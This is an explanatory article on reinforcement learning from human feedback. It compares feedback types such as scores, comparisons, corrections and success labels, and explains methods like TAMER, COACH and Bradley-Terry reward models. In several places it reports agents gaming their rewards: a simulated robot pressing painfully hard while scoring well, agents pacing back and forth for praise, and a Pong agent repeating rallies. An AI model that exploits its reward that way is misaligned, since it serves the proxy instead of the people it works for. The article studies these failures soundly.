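# Human feedback as a source of reward: which signals are easy to use and which people give reliably

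## What is a reward, and why would an agent get it from people?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that acts in some environment, learns by trial and error. The agent receives a number, called the reward, for what it does, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward over time. In the classic set-up, a programmer writes the rule that produces the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people instead judge the agent's behaviour, for example by scoring it or picking the better of two attempts, and an algorithm works out a reward from their answers. Researchers developed the method largely on games and robots. By 2023, it had become the central way of adapting large language models to what their users want (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning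 from Human Feedback*).

People can give feedback in many forms. Some already reach the algorithm as numbers, though people seem to use them inconsistently. People give other forms more naturally or more consistently, but the algorithm needs some theory of how people behave to infer a reward from that feedback.

### A robot arm and a mug of coffee

*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee from the top of a cabinet down to a table while a person sits nearby. At each time step, a program reads the arm's situation (the positions and speeds of its joints) and chooses an action (the turning forces to apply at those joints). The policy is the rule that picks an action in each situation. A trajectory is one complete run from cabinet to table, recorded as a sequence of situations and actions. A segment is a short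 piece of a trajectory, such as the moment when the mug passes the person's shoulder.

The person has views about how the mug should move. Losey and colleagues write these views as a reward made of features and weights. Features are measurable aspects of the situation, scaled from 0 to 1, such as how upright the mug is or how close it stays to the table. Weights set how much each feature matters. The reward at a time step is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight, minus a penalty for any effort the person spends pushing the arm.

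As an invented example, suppose one path keeps the mug perfectly upright (uprightness 1.0) but high above the table (closeness 0.2), while another tilts it (uprightness 0.5) but keeps it low (closeness 0.9). A person who gives uprightness a weight of 3 and closeness a weight of 1 values the upright path at 3.2 per step and the tilted one at 2.4. If the weights are swapped, the values become 1.6 and 3.2, so the tilted path is better. Even if the arm measures both features accurately, it can't tell which path to take without the weights, which only the person knows. The weights also differ between people and, as Losey and colleagues note, from one day to the next.

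The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of rewards along a trajectory. Later rewards often count for less. With rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. If γ is 0.9, a spill ten steps away counts about a third as much as a spill now. The same policy can lead to different trajectories, depending on chance and where the arm starts, so the agent aims for the highest average return.

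### Why the programmer's own formula goes wrong

The simplest option would be for the programmer to write the reward down, for example as a reward of 1 when the mug stands upright on the table and 0 otherwise. That is close to what the person wants, but an arm that starts out moving at random will almost never get the 1, so it has nothing to learn from. The usual remedy is to add partial credit for gripping the mug or getting nearer the table. The agent then learns faster, but it may learn to collect the partial credit in ways nobody intended. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes these as the two ends of a scale, from rewards that are easy to optimise but poorly aligned with the designer's intent to rewards that are well aligned but hard to optimise.

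The same paper has a case similar to that of the mug and the nearby human. A simulated robot was meant to scratch a patient's itch. Its learned policy earned at least three quarters of the benchmark's built-in reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. A task description usually covers what to achieve and leaves out most of how to do it. People fill in the rest without thinking about it, whereas an optimiser gives no weight to anything the reward formula omits.

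A person watching the robot would have objected at once, which is the basic reason to ask people for rewards. But people cannot simply replace the formula by giving a number after every action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons: it takes too much effort, the agent would have to wait for each number, and people find it hard to give such numbers consistently.

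Most current methods therefore put a reward model between the people and the agent. This is a function, usually a neural network, that predicts the reward for behaviour nobody has judged. People give feedback on a sample of the agent's behaviour, and an algorithm adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit their answers. The agent then practises, treating the model's predictions as the true reward, and its new behaviour supplies the next sample. People can answer at their own pace, and a modest number of answers can be used to reward a much larger number of actions. But an error in the answers, or in how the algorithm uses them, spreads to everything the reward model scores. Casper and colleagues add that such a model learns to predict human approval, which can differ from what is good for the human.

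### Two kinds of ease

The person by the table can let the robot know what they want in several ways. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, distinguish three. A person gives a demonstration by guiding the arm through the whole task, a correction by pushing or twisting it to fix part of the motion, and a preference by watching the robot's attempts and ranking them. The simplest preference compares two attempts. The person might also give feedback by hitting the stop button, saying "careful with that", or wincing.

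When researchers call one of these "easy", they can mean two quite different things.

A signal can be easy to use because the algorithm needs to do little to interpret it. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a translation step that every system needs. This step takes a raw measurement, such as a button press or a camera image of a face, identifies the stretch of behaviour the person was reacting to, and assigns it a value. If a button or slider is attached to a particular clip, the system can use the measurement as it is. A spoken remark needs a statistical model, such as a classifier that labels remarks negative, neutral or positive and returns −1, 0 or +1. If the person says "careful" just after the agent moves a mug past their shoulder, the system may link the remark to the wrong segment or score a serious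 complaint as a mild reminder.

The other meaning is that the person has little to do. Metz and colleagues count both mental effort and time here. Wincing takes no effort, pressing a button takes very little, and steering a many-jointed arm along a good path takes concentration and some skill.

Signals that are easy for people to give are often hard for an algorithm to use, and vice versa. A wince takes no effort, but an algorithm has trouble interpreting it. An algorithm can use a score from 0 to 10 directly, but the person has to decide what a 6 means. People naturally push on a robot's arm when it brings a mug too close, but the robot's sensors register only a force at one instant, so the algorithm has to infer the path the person would have liked. A thumbs-up is easy both to give and to use, but it carries very little information.

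### What makes an answer worth having

Ease of either kind leaves open whether the answer is any good. Four further properties matter for that.

A person's feedback is reliable to the extent that their answers agree with each other and with what they want. Researchers can check whether the answers agree with each other by showing the person the same clip twice. It is much harder to check whether the answers match what the person wants, because nobody can observe that directly.

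Bias is consistent error in one direction. A person who always rates fast movements lower, although the speed does not really bother them, will pass any test that repeats questions but still teach the arm to move too slowly. Collecting more answers tends to average out random errors but not a bias. To detect bias, Metz and colleagues suggest comparing people's answers with a reference set whose correct values the experimenter already knows. This is feasible in a laboratory task with a known reward, but rarely elsewhere.

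Informativeness is how much one answer narrows down the rewards the person could have in mind. If both paths on offer keep the mug upright, the agent learns nothing from the person's choice about how much they mind a spill. So the informativeness of a type of feedback varies with the question and with what the agent already knows.

The last property is the time each answer takes. A demonstration may carry more information than a comparison, but if a person can make ten comparisons in the time one demonstration takes, the demonstration should be judged against all ten.

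Metz and colleagues make finer distinctions, with seven quality criteria. Precision (low variation when someone answers again), unbiasedness and informativeness matter for the reward model. Two more concern the person giving feedback. Ease includes the time it takes, and expressiveness is whether the available form lets people say what they intend. The other two concern the interface. Definiteness is whether the system has information about how uncertain an answer is, and context independence is whether the answer would have been the same after a different clip or with different options.

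They also classify the feedback itself, along nine dimensions:

- the person's intent (to evaluate, instruct or describe, or no intent at all)
- whether the person expresses it explicitly or implicitly
- whether the person volunteers it or responds to a request
- whether it judges one thing alone or relative to another
- whether it concerns a particular instance, a general feature, or the circumstances of the feedback itself
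- whether its target is something the person observed or something they imagined
- how long a stretch of behaviour it covers
- how many possible answers there are
- whether it is the only source of reward or one among several

Some of these change how an algorithm should interpret an answer. For example, silence may count as mild approval when people comment only if they feel like it, but it means nothing if they never had the chance to comment.

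Metz and colleagues use these dimensions to predict how consistent each kind of feedback will be. Demonstrations should vary most from one occasion to the next, because the person has to invent a trajectory from an enormous number of possibilities. Corrections should vary less, because they start from something the robot actually did. Judgments of behavior already on the screen leave still less room for variation. Comparisons of two observed attempts should be the most consistent, because there are few answers to choose from and the person can judge each attempt against the other.

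The reasoning is plausible, but the framework is based on a survey of 141 papers and rounds of expert discussion, not on measurements of consistency across all these types. Inconsistency is also hard to define. A person might demonstrate moving the mug along two different paths that suit them equally well, and that variation is not an error.

### The main feedback types

The table lists the eight feedback types that matter most here. The conversion column follows several sources, above all *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020), which treats each kind of feedback as a choice the person makes among possible robot behaviours. The reliability column gives expectations based on the work of Metz, Casper, Kaufmann and their colleagues. These expectations need to be tested against the evidence, and some may well be wrong.

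| Feedback type | How an algorithm gets a reward from it | How reliably people should give it |
|---|---|---|
| Binary score (good or bad) | Uses +1 or −1 as the reward, or trains a reward model to predict the label | Fairly steady, as there are only two answers; people probably praise more than they blame |
| Scale score (such as 0 to 10) | Uses the number itself, or treats it as a grade and estimates where each grade begins | Less steady; people use the scale differently, and the order of the clips shifts their scores |
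| Comparison | Finds rewards that make the chosen attempts likely winners, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in value into a probability of choice | The steadiest, provided the two attempts are comparable |
| Demonstration | Looks for rewards under which the person's own trajectory is close to the best possible | Varies most between occasions, and depends on the person's skill |
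| Correction | Extends the push into a full corrected trajectory and ranks it above the original | In between; a push can also change things the person meant to leave alone |
| Stop | Ranks "halt here" above "carry on as planned" | Clear as a sign of trouble; the timing depends on how tolerant the person is |
| Language | Sorts remarks by sentiment, or works out which trajectories would fit the words | Uneven; wording is imprecise and varies between speakers and cultures |
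| Involuntary reaction (a wince, a glance) | Trains a model to map faces, gaze or gestures to a value | Uneven between people, with errors from the sensor and the model on top |

Even the simplest conversions of feedback into reward require a decision about what the person meant. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) treats a rating as placing a trajectory in one of several bands, not as an amount of reward. The bands can have different widths, because the step from 3 to 4 may not mean as much to a person as the step from 9 to 10.

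### Richness against efficiency

Casper and colleagues say that RLHF faces "a tradeoff between the richness and efficiency of feedback types". They call the problem fundamental, meaning that fully overcoming it would require a method that is no longer RLHF. In their account, comparisons are the most common form of feedback in practice, but they give no precise information about how strongly a person prefers one option to another. Scores can express that strength, but they take more thought and annotators agree on them less. Picking a label from a list is quick, but it misleads the algorithm if the list lacks the answer the person wanted. Corrections take effort and skill. Language can convey a lot in one remark, but it is difficult to capture in a reward model.

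These types of feedback are inefficient in different ways. Corrections mostly take more work from the person, while language is harder for the algorithm to interpret. A scale score carries more information than a comparison and needs almost no conversion, but much of its inefficiency comes from noise. A designer could reasonably accept one of these drawbacks but not another. Computing power may be cheaper than an expert's time, and noise matters less to a team that can ask every question five times.

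Types of feedback also differ in what they reveal about the reward. Baur and colleagues point out that each type leaves a different part of it undetermined. A stop marks behaviour as unacceptable without indicating what would have been better. A comparison ranks two attempts but leaves open how the person would trade off anything beyond them. Even a demonstration constrains the reward only along the path the person showed. For example, someone who guides the mug flawlessly down to the table hasn't shown the arm what to do if they stand up halfway through.

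## What happens when a person's score is used directly as the reward?

The simplest design has no reward model. A person watches the agent and presses one key for "good" and another for "bad", and the learning algorithm treats each press as a reward of +1 or −1, like points in a game. A programmer can set this up in minutes. But the design assumes that people give praise and blame the way a formula assigns points, and early experiments gave good reason to doubt that.

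### Cobot and the kitchen robot

*Cobot* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2001) describes an early large trial of a program in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world whose users chat in shared rooms. The program could do nine things unprompted, such as introducing two users, changing the subject or starting a word game called a roll call. Users could type "reward" or "punish" at it, and it also counted everyday LambdaMOO verbs like "hug" and "spank" as weaker versions of the same signals. Cobot acted only every few minutes, and any feedback that arrived before its next action counted towards the previous one.

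Over five months in 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions, and users responded to 3,171 of them, about one in twenty. Of the 254 people who gave any feedback, 218 gave it 20 times or fewer. The method worked very well for one enthusiast, "User M", who gave feedback 594 times. User M had been rewarding roll calls, and Cobot learned to pick them with a probability of 0.99. For most other users, Cobot learned almost no preference.

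Oddly, Cobot's average reward, the usual sign of whether reinforcement learning is working, went down. Isbell and colleagues suggest that people got bored with things they had liked at first, and that satisfied people stopped pressing anything. Even User M gave feedback less often as Cobot's behaviour came to match M's taste. If each press is the reward, the behaviour people were happiest with received less and less reward.

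Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, tested whether human rewards fit the assumptions of reinforcement learning algorithms. Eighteen people trained Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake. They could send a reward between −1 and 1 at any moment by dragging a bar with the mouse, and could click on an object to show that the reward was about it. The robot ran Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the return that will follow each action in each situation. All but one of the participants taught the robot the task, so using a person's score directly as the reward can work.

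The experimenters had told participants to use the reward bar for feedback, but many used it to tell the robot what to do next. The clearest case is praise for an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf. The robot had done nothing good with it yet, so the praise could only mean "use this next". Fifteen of the 18 participants gave such rewards, and the algorithm credited all of them to what had already happened.

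They also praised more than they blamed, with positive rewards making up 69.8% of the total. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people were trying to encourage the robot, or that they gave up on blame because it had no visible effect. A Q-learning agent may keep behaving the same way for a while after a negative reward.

The kitchen participants gave more feedback as training went on, at least over the first three quarters of a session, whereas Cobot's users gave less. Several kitchen participants said they had noticed that their feedback was helping. In both studies, the amount of feedback depended on what people believed about the learner as well as on how well the learner was doing. MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen* page reports that agents designed around these teaching habits learned faster.

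### Why praise can keep an agent from its goal

A surplus of praise causes problems when the rewards are added up, even though the agent still gets more for good steps than for bad ones.

Suppose a robot has to walk four steps down a corridor to a door, and the episode ends when it gets there. A person gives +1 for each step towards the door and −0.5 for each step back. The discount factor is 0.99, so a reward one step later counts for 1% less. Walking straight to the door earns

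1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ ≈ 3.9.

Now suppose the robot steps forward, then back, then forward again, and never stops. Each round trip is worth 1 − 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505, and each later round trip counts for 0.99² = 0.9801 times as much as the one before. The total is

0.505 / (1 − 0.9801) ≈ 25.4.

Pacing up and down earns more than six times as much reward as doing the task. Although the person has scored every step sensibly, an algorithm that maximises return perfectly will never reach the door. A bonus at the door helps only if it is very large. For a robot standing next to the door, the last step would have to earn nearly 25 to beat another round of pacing.

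Either of two changes to the numbers removes the problem. The designer can set the penalty for a step back to 1, which makes pacing worth only about 0.5. Or the designer can make the robot more short-sighted by lowering its discount factor. With these scores, the robot goes to the door whenever the discount factor is below about 0.82, because it then gives little weight to the praise it could collect later by turning round.

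Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call such loops "positive circuits" and measured how often people create them. They first checked whether people also gave more praise than blame outside the kitchen task. In two of their earlier experiments, 27 people had trained agents to play Tetris and 19 had trained a simulated car to rock its way out of a valley. Of these 46 people, 45 gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave more praise than blame even though their agents could not clear ten lines in a game.

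They then fitted a reward model to the feedback from each of the 19 car trainers and trained a new agent on each model under different discount factors. With no discounting (a factor of 1), all 19 agents performed as badly as possible. With a factor of 0.99, 18 of them did. The problem was the objective rather than the learning algorithm, since all 19 agents collected more predicted human reward with a factor of 1 than with a factor of 0, where only the next reward counts.

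That test had a weakness: people had trained the original agents under one discount factor, and Knox and Stone evaluated the results under others. Trainers adapt to the learner in front of them, so they might have given different rewards to a far-sighted agent. In a second experiment, which removed this mismatch, volunteers from an online work platform each trained a simulated robot to cross a grid of 30 squares, using an agent with one of five discount factors. Success again fell as the discount factor rose. Of the 42 resulting reward models, 35 contained at least one loop that an undiscounted agent would repeat for ever.

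Half of the trainers who gave more blame than praise also created a loop. Generous scores in one part of the grid are enough to create one, even if the trainer is strict on average.

The paper also helps explain why earlier designers chose low discount factors for systems trained by people. When programmers write the reward, they rarely use a discount factor below 0.9. Knox and Stone found that systems trained by people mostly used lower ones, including 0.7 for Cobot and 0.75 for the kitchen robot. Nobody had pointed out or explained this pattern before.

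### Sending the robot back to the start

An agent that maximizes only the next reward can learn which step to take from each square, but it doesn't learn where the steps lead, so the person has to teach it every move.

Knox and Stone therefore tried another remedy. When the robot reached the goal, they moved it back to the start and let the rewards continue instead of ending the episode. In the corridor, the robot can then earn +1 on every step for ever, even after reaching the door. That is worth 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, compared with 25 for pacing.

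With this change, agents with a discount factor of 0.99 learned as well as short-sighted ones, and what they learned was more general. Knox and Stone started the 19 successful agents from this group on each of ten squares that were off the best route, and 18 reached the goal from all ten. When they blocked the route just before the goal, 9 of the 19 found another way, but none of the agents trained with a factor of 0 or 0.7 did.

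The remedy relied on an algorithm that recalculated the value of every square about 40 times per step, which is feasible for 30 squares but not for most real tasks. When Knox and Stone switched to an algorithm that mostly updates squares near the robot, the average time to first reach the goal rose from 93 steps to 272. They again attribute this to the surplus of praise. Squares the robot has visited acquire positive values while unexplored ones stay at zero, so the robot keeps returning to the squares it has visited. They recommend short-sighted learning for practical use and treat far-sighted learning as a research problem.

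### Praise as a message

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, found evidence that people use reward to tell the learner which actions are right and expect it to work out the message. They don't think of reward as something the learner will try to accumulate. This suggests that people aren't simply being too generous.

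In their first experiment, 39 people trained virtual dogs on a grid of nine tiles to follow a path to a house without walking on the garden. After each isolated move, the person chose a response on a scale from a mild electric shock, through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to a few treats. Ho and colleagues also asked the participants which sequences of treatment a dog would like overall, such as whether it would rather have two scoldings followed by two rounds of praise or be left alone. The researchers could then look for loops by each person's own standards, without assuming how many scoldings offset a treat.

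By this test, 36 of the 39 participants had created at least one loop that they themselves thought a dog would enjoy. Yet their praise and punishment nearly balanced, with a mean response of −0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. A surplus of praise makes loops worse, but people create loops without one if they praise each correct step and don't punish the way back severely enough.

Ho and colleagues tested whether people would stop praising steps along the path once they saw a dog exploiting that praise. They had 180 people train dogs that actually learned from feedback. Some dogs ran algorithms that maximise reward, while others treated each response as evidence about which action the teacher considered correct. People could teach the whole task to the second kind. The reward-maximising dogs learned to stay on the path, then collected praise there without going into the house. Their trainers did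 not reduce praise for steps along the path any more than the other trainers did.

A simulated teacher that praised the dogs only for entering the house, and punished them for wandering and walking backwards, succeeded with every algorithm. So the dogs could be taught, but people didn't teach that way. The pattern was much the same when the dogs stopped making random exploratory moves.

Knox and Stone's results seem to conflict with this, since people who trained far-sighted agents gave a larger share of negative feedback. One trainer said that only the punishment key seemed to work. The findings are compatible if people scold a pacing agent more but still praise each step forward. That would make the feedback more negative overall without removing the loop.

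If Ho and colleagues are right, the mistake is using a person's score directly as the reward, and an algorithm should start from what people mean by the score. TAMER, COACH and policy shaping are three attempts to do this, and each assumes a different meaning.

### TAMER: predict the score and look no further

TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, assumes that the person giving the scores has already considered where each action will lead. For example, someone praises a step towards the door because of where it leads. The agent therefore doesn't need to add up future praise. It only needs to choose the action the person would score highest now, which is equivalent to using a discount factor of 0. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the same idea as treating each score as a sample of the action's long-run value under the best policy.

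The first of TAMER's three parts links each key press to the actions it could be about. People need time to react, so the agent has usually moved on by the time they press a key. TAMER divides each press among the actions that could have caused it, in proportion to how likely each one is, with shares that add up to 1. For the grid experiments, Knox and Stone assumed that a press referred to something 0.15 to 0.4 seconds earlier, with every moment in that window equally likely.

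Suppose a faster robot chooses a new action every tenth of a second, and a person presses "good" one second into the run. The window lasts from 0.60 to 0.85 seconds. The action that began at 0.6 seconds fills 0.10 of the window's 0.25 seconds, so it gets a share of 0.4. The next action also gets 0.4, and the action that began at 0.8 seconds gets 0.2 because it overlaps only the last 0.05 seconds of the window. If the person presses twice in quick succession, the shares from both presses add up, so people can express stronger approval by pressing faster.

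TAMER then fits a reward model to these totals by ordinary supervised learning. The model still predicts praise after the person has stopped pressing, which partly makes up for the lack of feedback that caused problems for Cobot. Knox and Stone suggest giving recent presses more weight, since a trainer's standards shift during a session.

Finally, the agent takes the action with the highest predicted score. In the corridor, the model predicts about +1 for a step forward and −0.5 for a step back, so the robot walks to the door. It does not try to maximize a total score over time, so it has no reason to pace back and forth.

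Early versions of TAMER used simple models on tasks with compact descriptions, such as Tetris. *Deep TAMER* (2017) instead used a deep neural network that works from screen images. After only 15 minutes of human feedback, the agent played the Atari game Bowling better than its human trainers, though the game had been hard for standard deep reinforcement learning. However, Bowling suits the method because a spectator can easily tell whether the ball is heading for the pins.

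TAMER assumes that the trainer's scores already account for an action's later consequences, which limits the agent. It learns to predict which actions the trainer approves of but not why, so it can't replan when something blocks the route. Its choices are also only as good as the trainer's foresight. If the trainer praises a promising-looking step that leads to a dead end, the agent will take that step every time.

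### COACH: treat the score as an advantage

Real teachers adjust their scores to what they expect of the learner. A parent claps when a toddler takes three steps but not when a ten-year-old does. TAMER assumes instead that the same action in the same situation gets the same score, regardless of who or what performs it.

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) builds this into an algorithm called COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. It assumes that a score reports the action's advantage, meaning how much better the action is than what the agent would do on average in that situation. As a formula,

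A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in situation s and then following the current policy, and V(s) is the expected return from simply following that policy.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a step forward always has a value of 3 and a step back a value of 1. If an agent goes forward half the time, its average is 2, so a step forward has an advantage of +1 and a step back has −1. Once the agent goes forward nine times in ten, its average is 2.8, and the advantages become +0.2 and −1.8. When it always goes forward, another step forward has an advantage of 0. Someone who scores actions by their advantage praises improvement, praises less as good behaviour becomes routine, and criticises lapses sharply. Cobot's satisfied users also behaved this way, and under COACH their silence does no damage.

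The algorithm itself is short. Many reinforcement learning systems pair an "actor", which holds the policy, with a "critic", a learned function that estimates the advantage of each action. COACH removes the critic and puts the person in its place. After each action it changes the policy's parameters θ by

Δθ = α · f · ∇ log π(a | s),

where f is the person's score, π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to the action, and α sets the size of the change. The gradient term is the direction that makes the action more likely. A positive score therefore raises the action's probability, a negative one lowers it, and a score of zero leaves the policy alone. In the corridor, praise for a step forward makes that step more likely next time, and the algorithm never calculates what endless praise would be worth.

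*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant of the method converges if people's scores are advantages. The proof relies on advantages averaging to zero under the current policy, as in the example above, where 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × (−1.8) = 0. The variant also gives earlier actions some credit for later scores. If those scores average to zero, the extra credit adds noise but does not bias the updates.

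According to the survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), a trainer used COACH to teach a physical robot, a small wheeled TurtleBot, to navigate and follow things, partly by building complicated behaviours out of simpler ones. The trainer gave scores of −1, +1 or +4.

COACH handles reaction time more crudely than TAMER. It assumes one fixed delay and assigns each score to the action taken that long before. The original work used a delay of 6 time steps, or 0.2 seconds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which combined COACH with deep neural networks, found that a delay of one time step, just over a second, worked for its task and trainers. These delays don't transfer to other setups. If a robot makes 30 decisions a second and its designer assumes a delay of 0.2 seconds, but the person takes a full second, COACH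 will credit each score to an action about 25 decisions after the one the person was judging.

People seem to score steps partly against the learner's current standard, as an advantage does, and partly against a fixed idea of what is correct. COACH and TAMER each capture part of this. In another experiment by Ho and colleagues, 41 people trained a dog that had secretly been programmed to improve on schedule. As the dog improved, people praised correct steps less, as COACH predicts. But after a week of flawless simulated days, they still gave these steps roughly 0.4 out of a maximum of 1, although the advantage was zero by then.

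### Policy shaping: count the votes

Policy shaping doesn't depend on the size of a person's score. *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"* (Yu, Aronson and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a method in which people say whether an action is correct, and their answers adjust a policy that the agent is learning from a separate reward in its environment. Each answer counts as a vote on the action and may be wrong.

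The method needs an estimate of how often the person votes correctly, which is usually written C. Say C is 0.8. Before any votes, the action is as likely to be right as wrong. Then two votes come in, both "good". If the action is right, the chance of this is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If it's wrong, both votes must be mistakes, and the chance is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. So the probability that the action is right is

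0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) ≈ 94%.

In general, if "good" leads by Δ votes, the probability is C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ). Only the lead matters, so five votes to three also gives 94%. A person who votes at random (C = 0.5) leaves the probability at 50% no matter how often they vote.

The agent can then multiply these probabilities by those of its own policy. Suppose exactly one of two possible actions is right, and the agent's experience so far gives it only a 30% chance. After two good votes for the right action, the weights are 0.3 × 0.94 for that action and 0.7 × 0.06 for the other, so the agent chooses the right one about 87% of the time. Two votes would barely change these probabilities if the agent's own experience overwhelmingly favored one action.

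Because the votes never enter the return, they can't create a loop. Repeating a praised action only makes the agent surer that the action is correct. In Ho and colleagues' experiment, people successfully taught dogs that ran a closely related method, which is probably the best evidence for reading scores as messages.

But the formula treats the votes as independent, and people repeat their mistakes. If someone wrongly believes that the robot should always keep left, ten of their votes carry little more information than one, yet with C at 0.8 the formula turns a lead of ten votes into near certainty. Yu and colleagues also found that people contradict some of their own good-or-bad answers on a second viewing, which makes C harder to estimate.

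A more basic difficulty is that "good" may not mean "correct". When Ho and colleagues sorted their 39 dog trainers by style, 15 rewarded right actions and punished wrong ones. Another 16 rewarded any action that was allowed, so they praised a dog for standing on the path even if it was walking away from the house. A vote-counting agent would treat that praise as proof that walking away was the right move. Most of these 16 trainers had mentioned the house when they described the task beforehand, so they had not misunderstood it; they were using praise to mean that an action was allowed.

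### Asking only whether it worked

Current robot training often avoids these problems by asking for much less. Someone looks at a finished attempt and records whether it succeeded.

In November 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence described a method of this kind called RECAP. The robot attempts a whole task, such as assembling a cardboard box or making an espresso, and a person labels the attempt a success or a failure. The system turns that label into a reward for every time step: −1 for each step until the end, then 0 if the attempt succeeded or a large penalty if it failed. A neural network learns to predict the return from any point in an attempt, which reflects how much longer the robot will need and how likely it is to fail. The system then marks each action by whether it improved on that prediction, and trains the policy to produce the ones that did.

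The company reports that on some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. These gains can't all be attributed to the labels, because the robot also learned from demonstrations and from people who took over the controls when it made mistakes.

Such a narrow score should work because the person judges something visible, such as whether a box is assembled, and the answer doesn't depend on how well the robot did before. Since the label covers the whole attempt, there is no need to guess how long the person took to react. RECAP also calculates the advantage of each action from many labelled attempts, whereas COACH relies on people to sense it.

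This reward also gives the agent no reason to go in loops. In the corridor, each step would now give a reward of −1, so pacing forever at a discount factor of 0.99 would total −100, while walking to the door would total about −4 at worst. Knox and Stone had considered making every reward negative for this reason, but rejected it because the programmer would have to know in advance that every way of ending the task was good. Otherwise the agent would end it by the quickest route, such as dropping the box. In one experiment they added a pit close to the start, and a trainer who only punished would have taught the agent to jump into it. A human label solves this because the person decides afterwards which endings count as successes, and the penalty for failure discourages the agent from failing just to end the task quickly.

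The label doesn't record how the robot did the task. An espresso counts as a success whether the robot set the cup down gently or banged it on the counter, as long as the person labelling the attempt doesn't object. Like the programmer's all-or-nothing reward for the mug, success labels are also useless to a robot that never succeeds. RECAP avoids this problem by starting with a robot that has already learned from human demonstrations to do the task some of the time.

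## How does a comparison become a reward, and what does it leave out?

A comparison can teach a robot things that a success label misses, such as that one failed attempt came closer than another, or that one robot set a cup down more gently. But the person gives a choice rather than a number, so the algorithm needs a rule that links rewards to choices.

### From a choice to a number

Most systems use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Say a reward model predicts returns of G₁ and G₂ for two segments, where the return is simply the sum of the rewards in the segment. The probability that a person prefers the first is then

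P₁ = exp(G₁) / (exp(G₁) + exp(G₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(G₁ − G₂))).

P₁ depends only on the difference between the two returns. For returns of 3 and 2, the difference is 1 and P₁ is about 73%. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Using this formula means assuming that people usually choose the better segment and make most of their mistakes when the returns are close. In the same way, the gap between two players' chess ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

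The training algorithm looks for rewards that make people's actual choices likely. It measures the misfit with the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is

loss = −(μ₁ ln P₁ + μ₂ ln P₂).

If the person chose the first segment, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If they called it a tie, both are ½. With returns of 3 and 2, choosing the first segment gives a loss of −ln 0.73 ≈ 0.31, and choosing the second gives −ln 0.27 ≈ 1.31. The algorithm adjusts the reward model to reduce the total loss over all comparisons. The answers that change the model most are those to which it gave a low probability. In this example, the gradient of the loss with respect to the two returns is almost three times as large when the person chooses the second segment as when they choose the first.

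A person judges a whole segment, but the reward model has to score every step in it. The model learns which steps mattered from many comparisons. If people keep rejecting segments where the mug tilts, whatever else happens in them, the model fits their choices better by giving a lower reward to the steps where it tilts.

### Backflips from 900 answers

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues combined this loss with deep neural networks and taught agents far more complex behaviour than earlier researchers had using human feedback.

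While the agent practises, the system picks pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person can choose either clip, call a tie or say that they can't tell. The system keeps retraining the reward model on the answers so far, leaving out the "can't tell" ones.

The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Without this assumption, one mistaken answer on a pair whose returns differ by 10 would add 10 to the loss, and the training algorithm would distort the rewards to fit it. With it, each answer has a probability of at least 5%, so a single answer can't add more than about 3.

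In most tests, the researchers chose tasks whose true reward they knew but hid from the agent. On eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop forwards, agents trained on 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. People took three to five seconds per comparison.

Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agents learned a good deal on most of them but often fell short of agents trained on the game's score. In Q*bert the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human feedback did better than one trained on the game's score with the same kind of algorithm. An agent driving at random rarely overtakes anyone, so it rarely scores, whereas people favoured any progress towards overtaking.

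The method also worked for behaviour that nobody had written a reward for. The researchers themselves gave 900 answers in less than an hour, and the one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright.

People had to keep giving comparisons while the agent learned. When the reward model was fitted only to comparisons collected at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and repeated the same rally endlessly.

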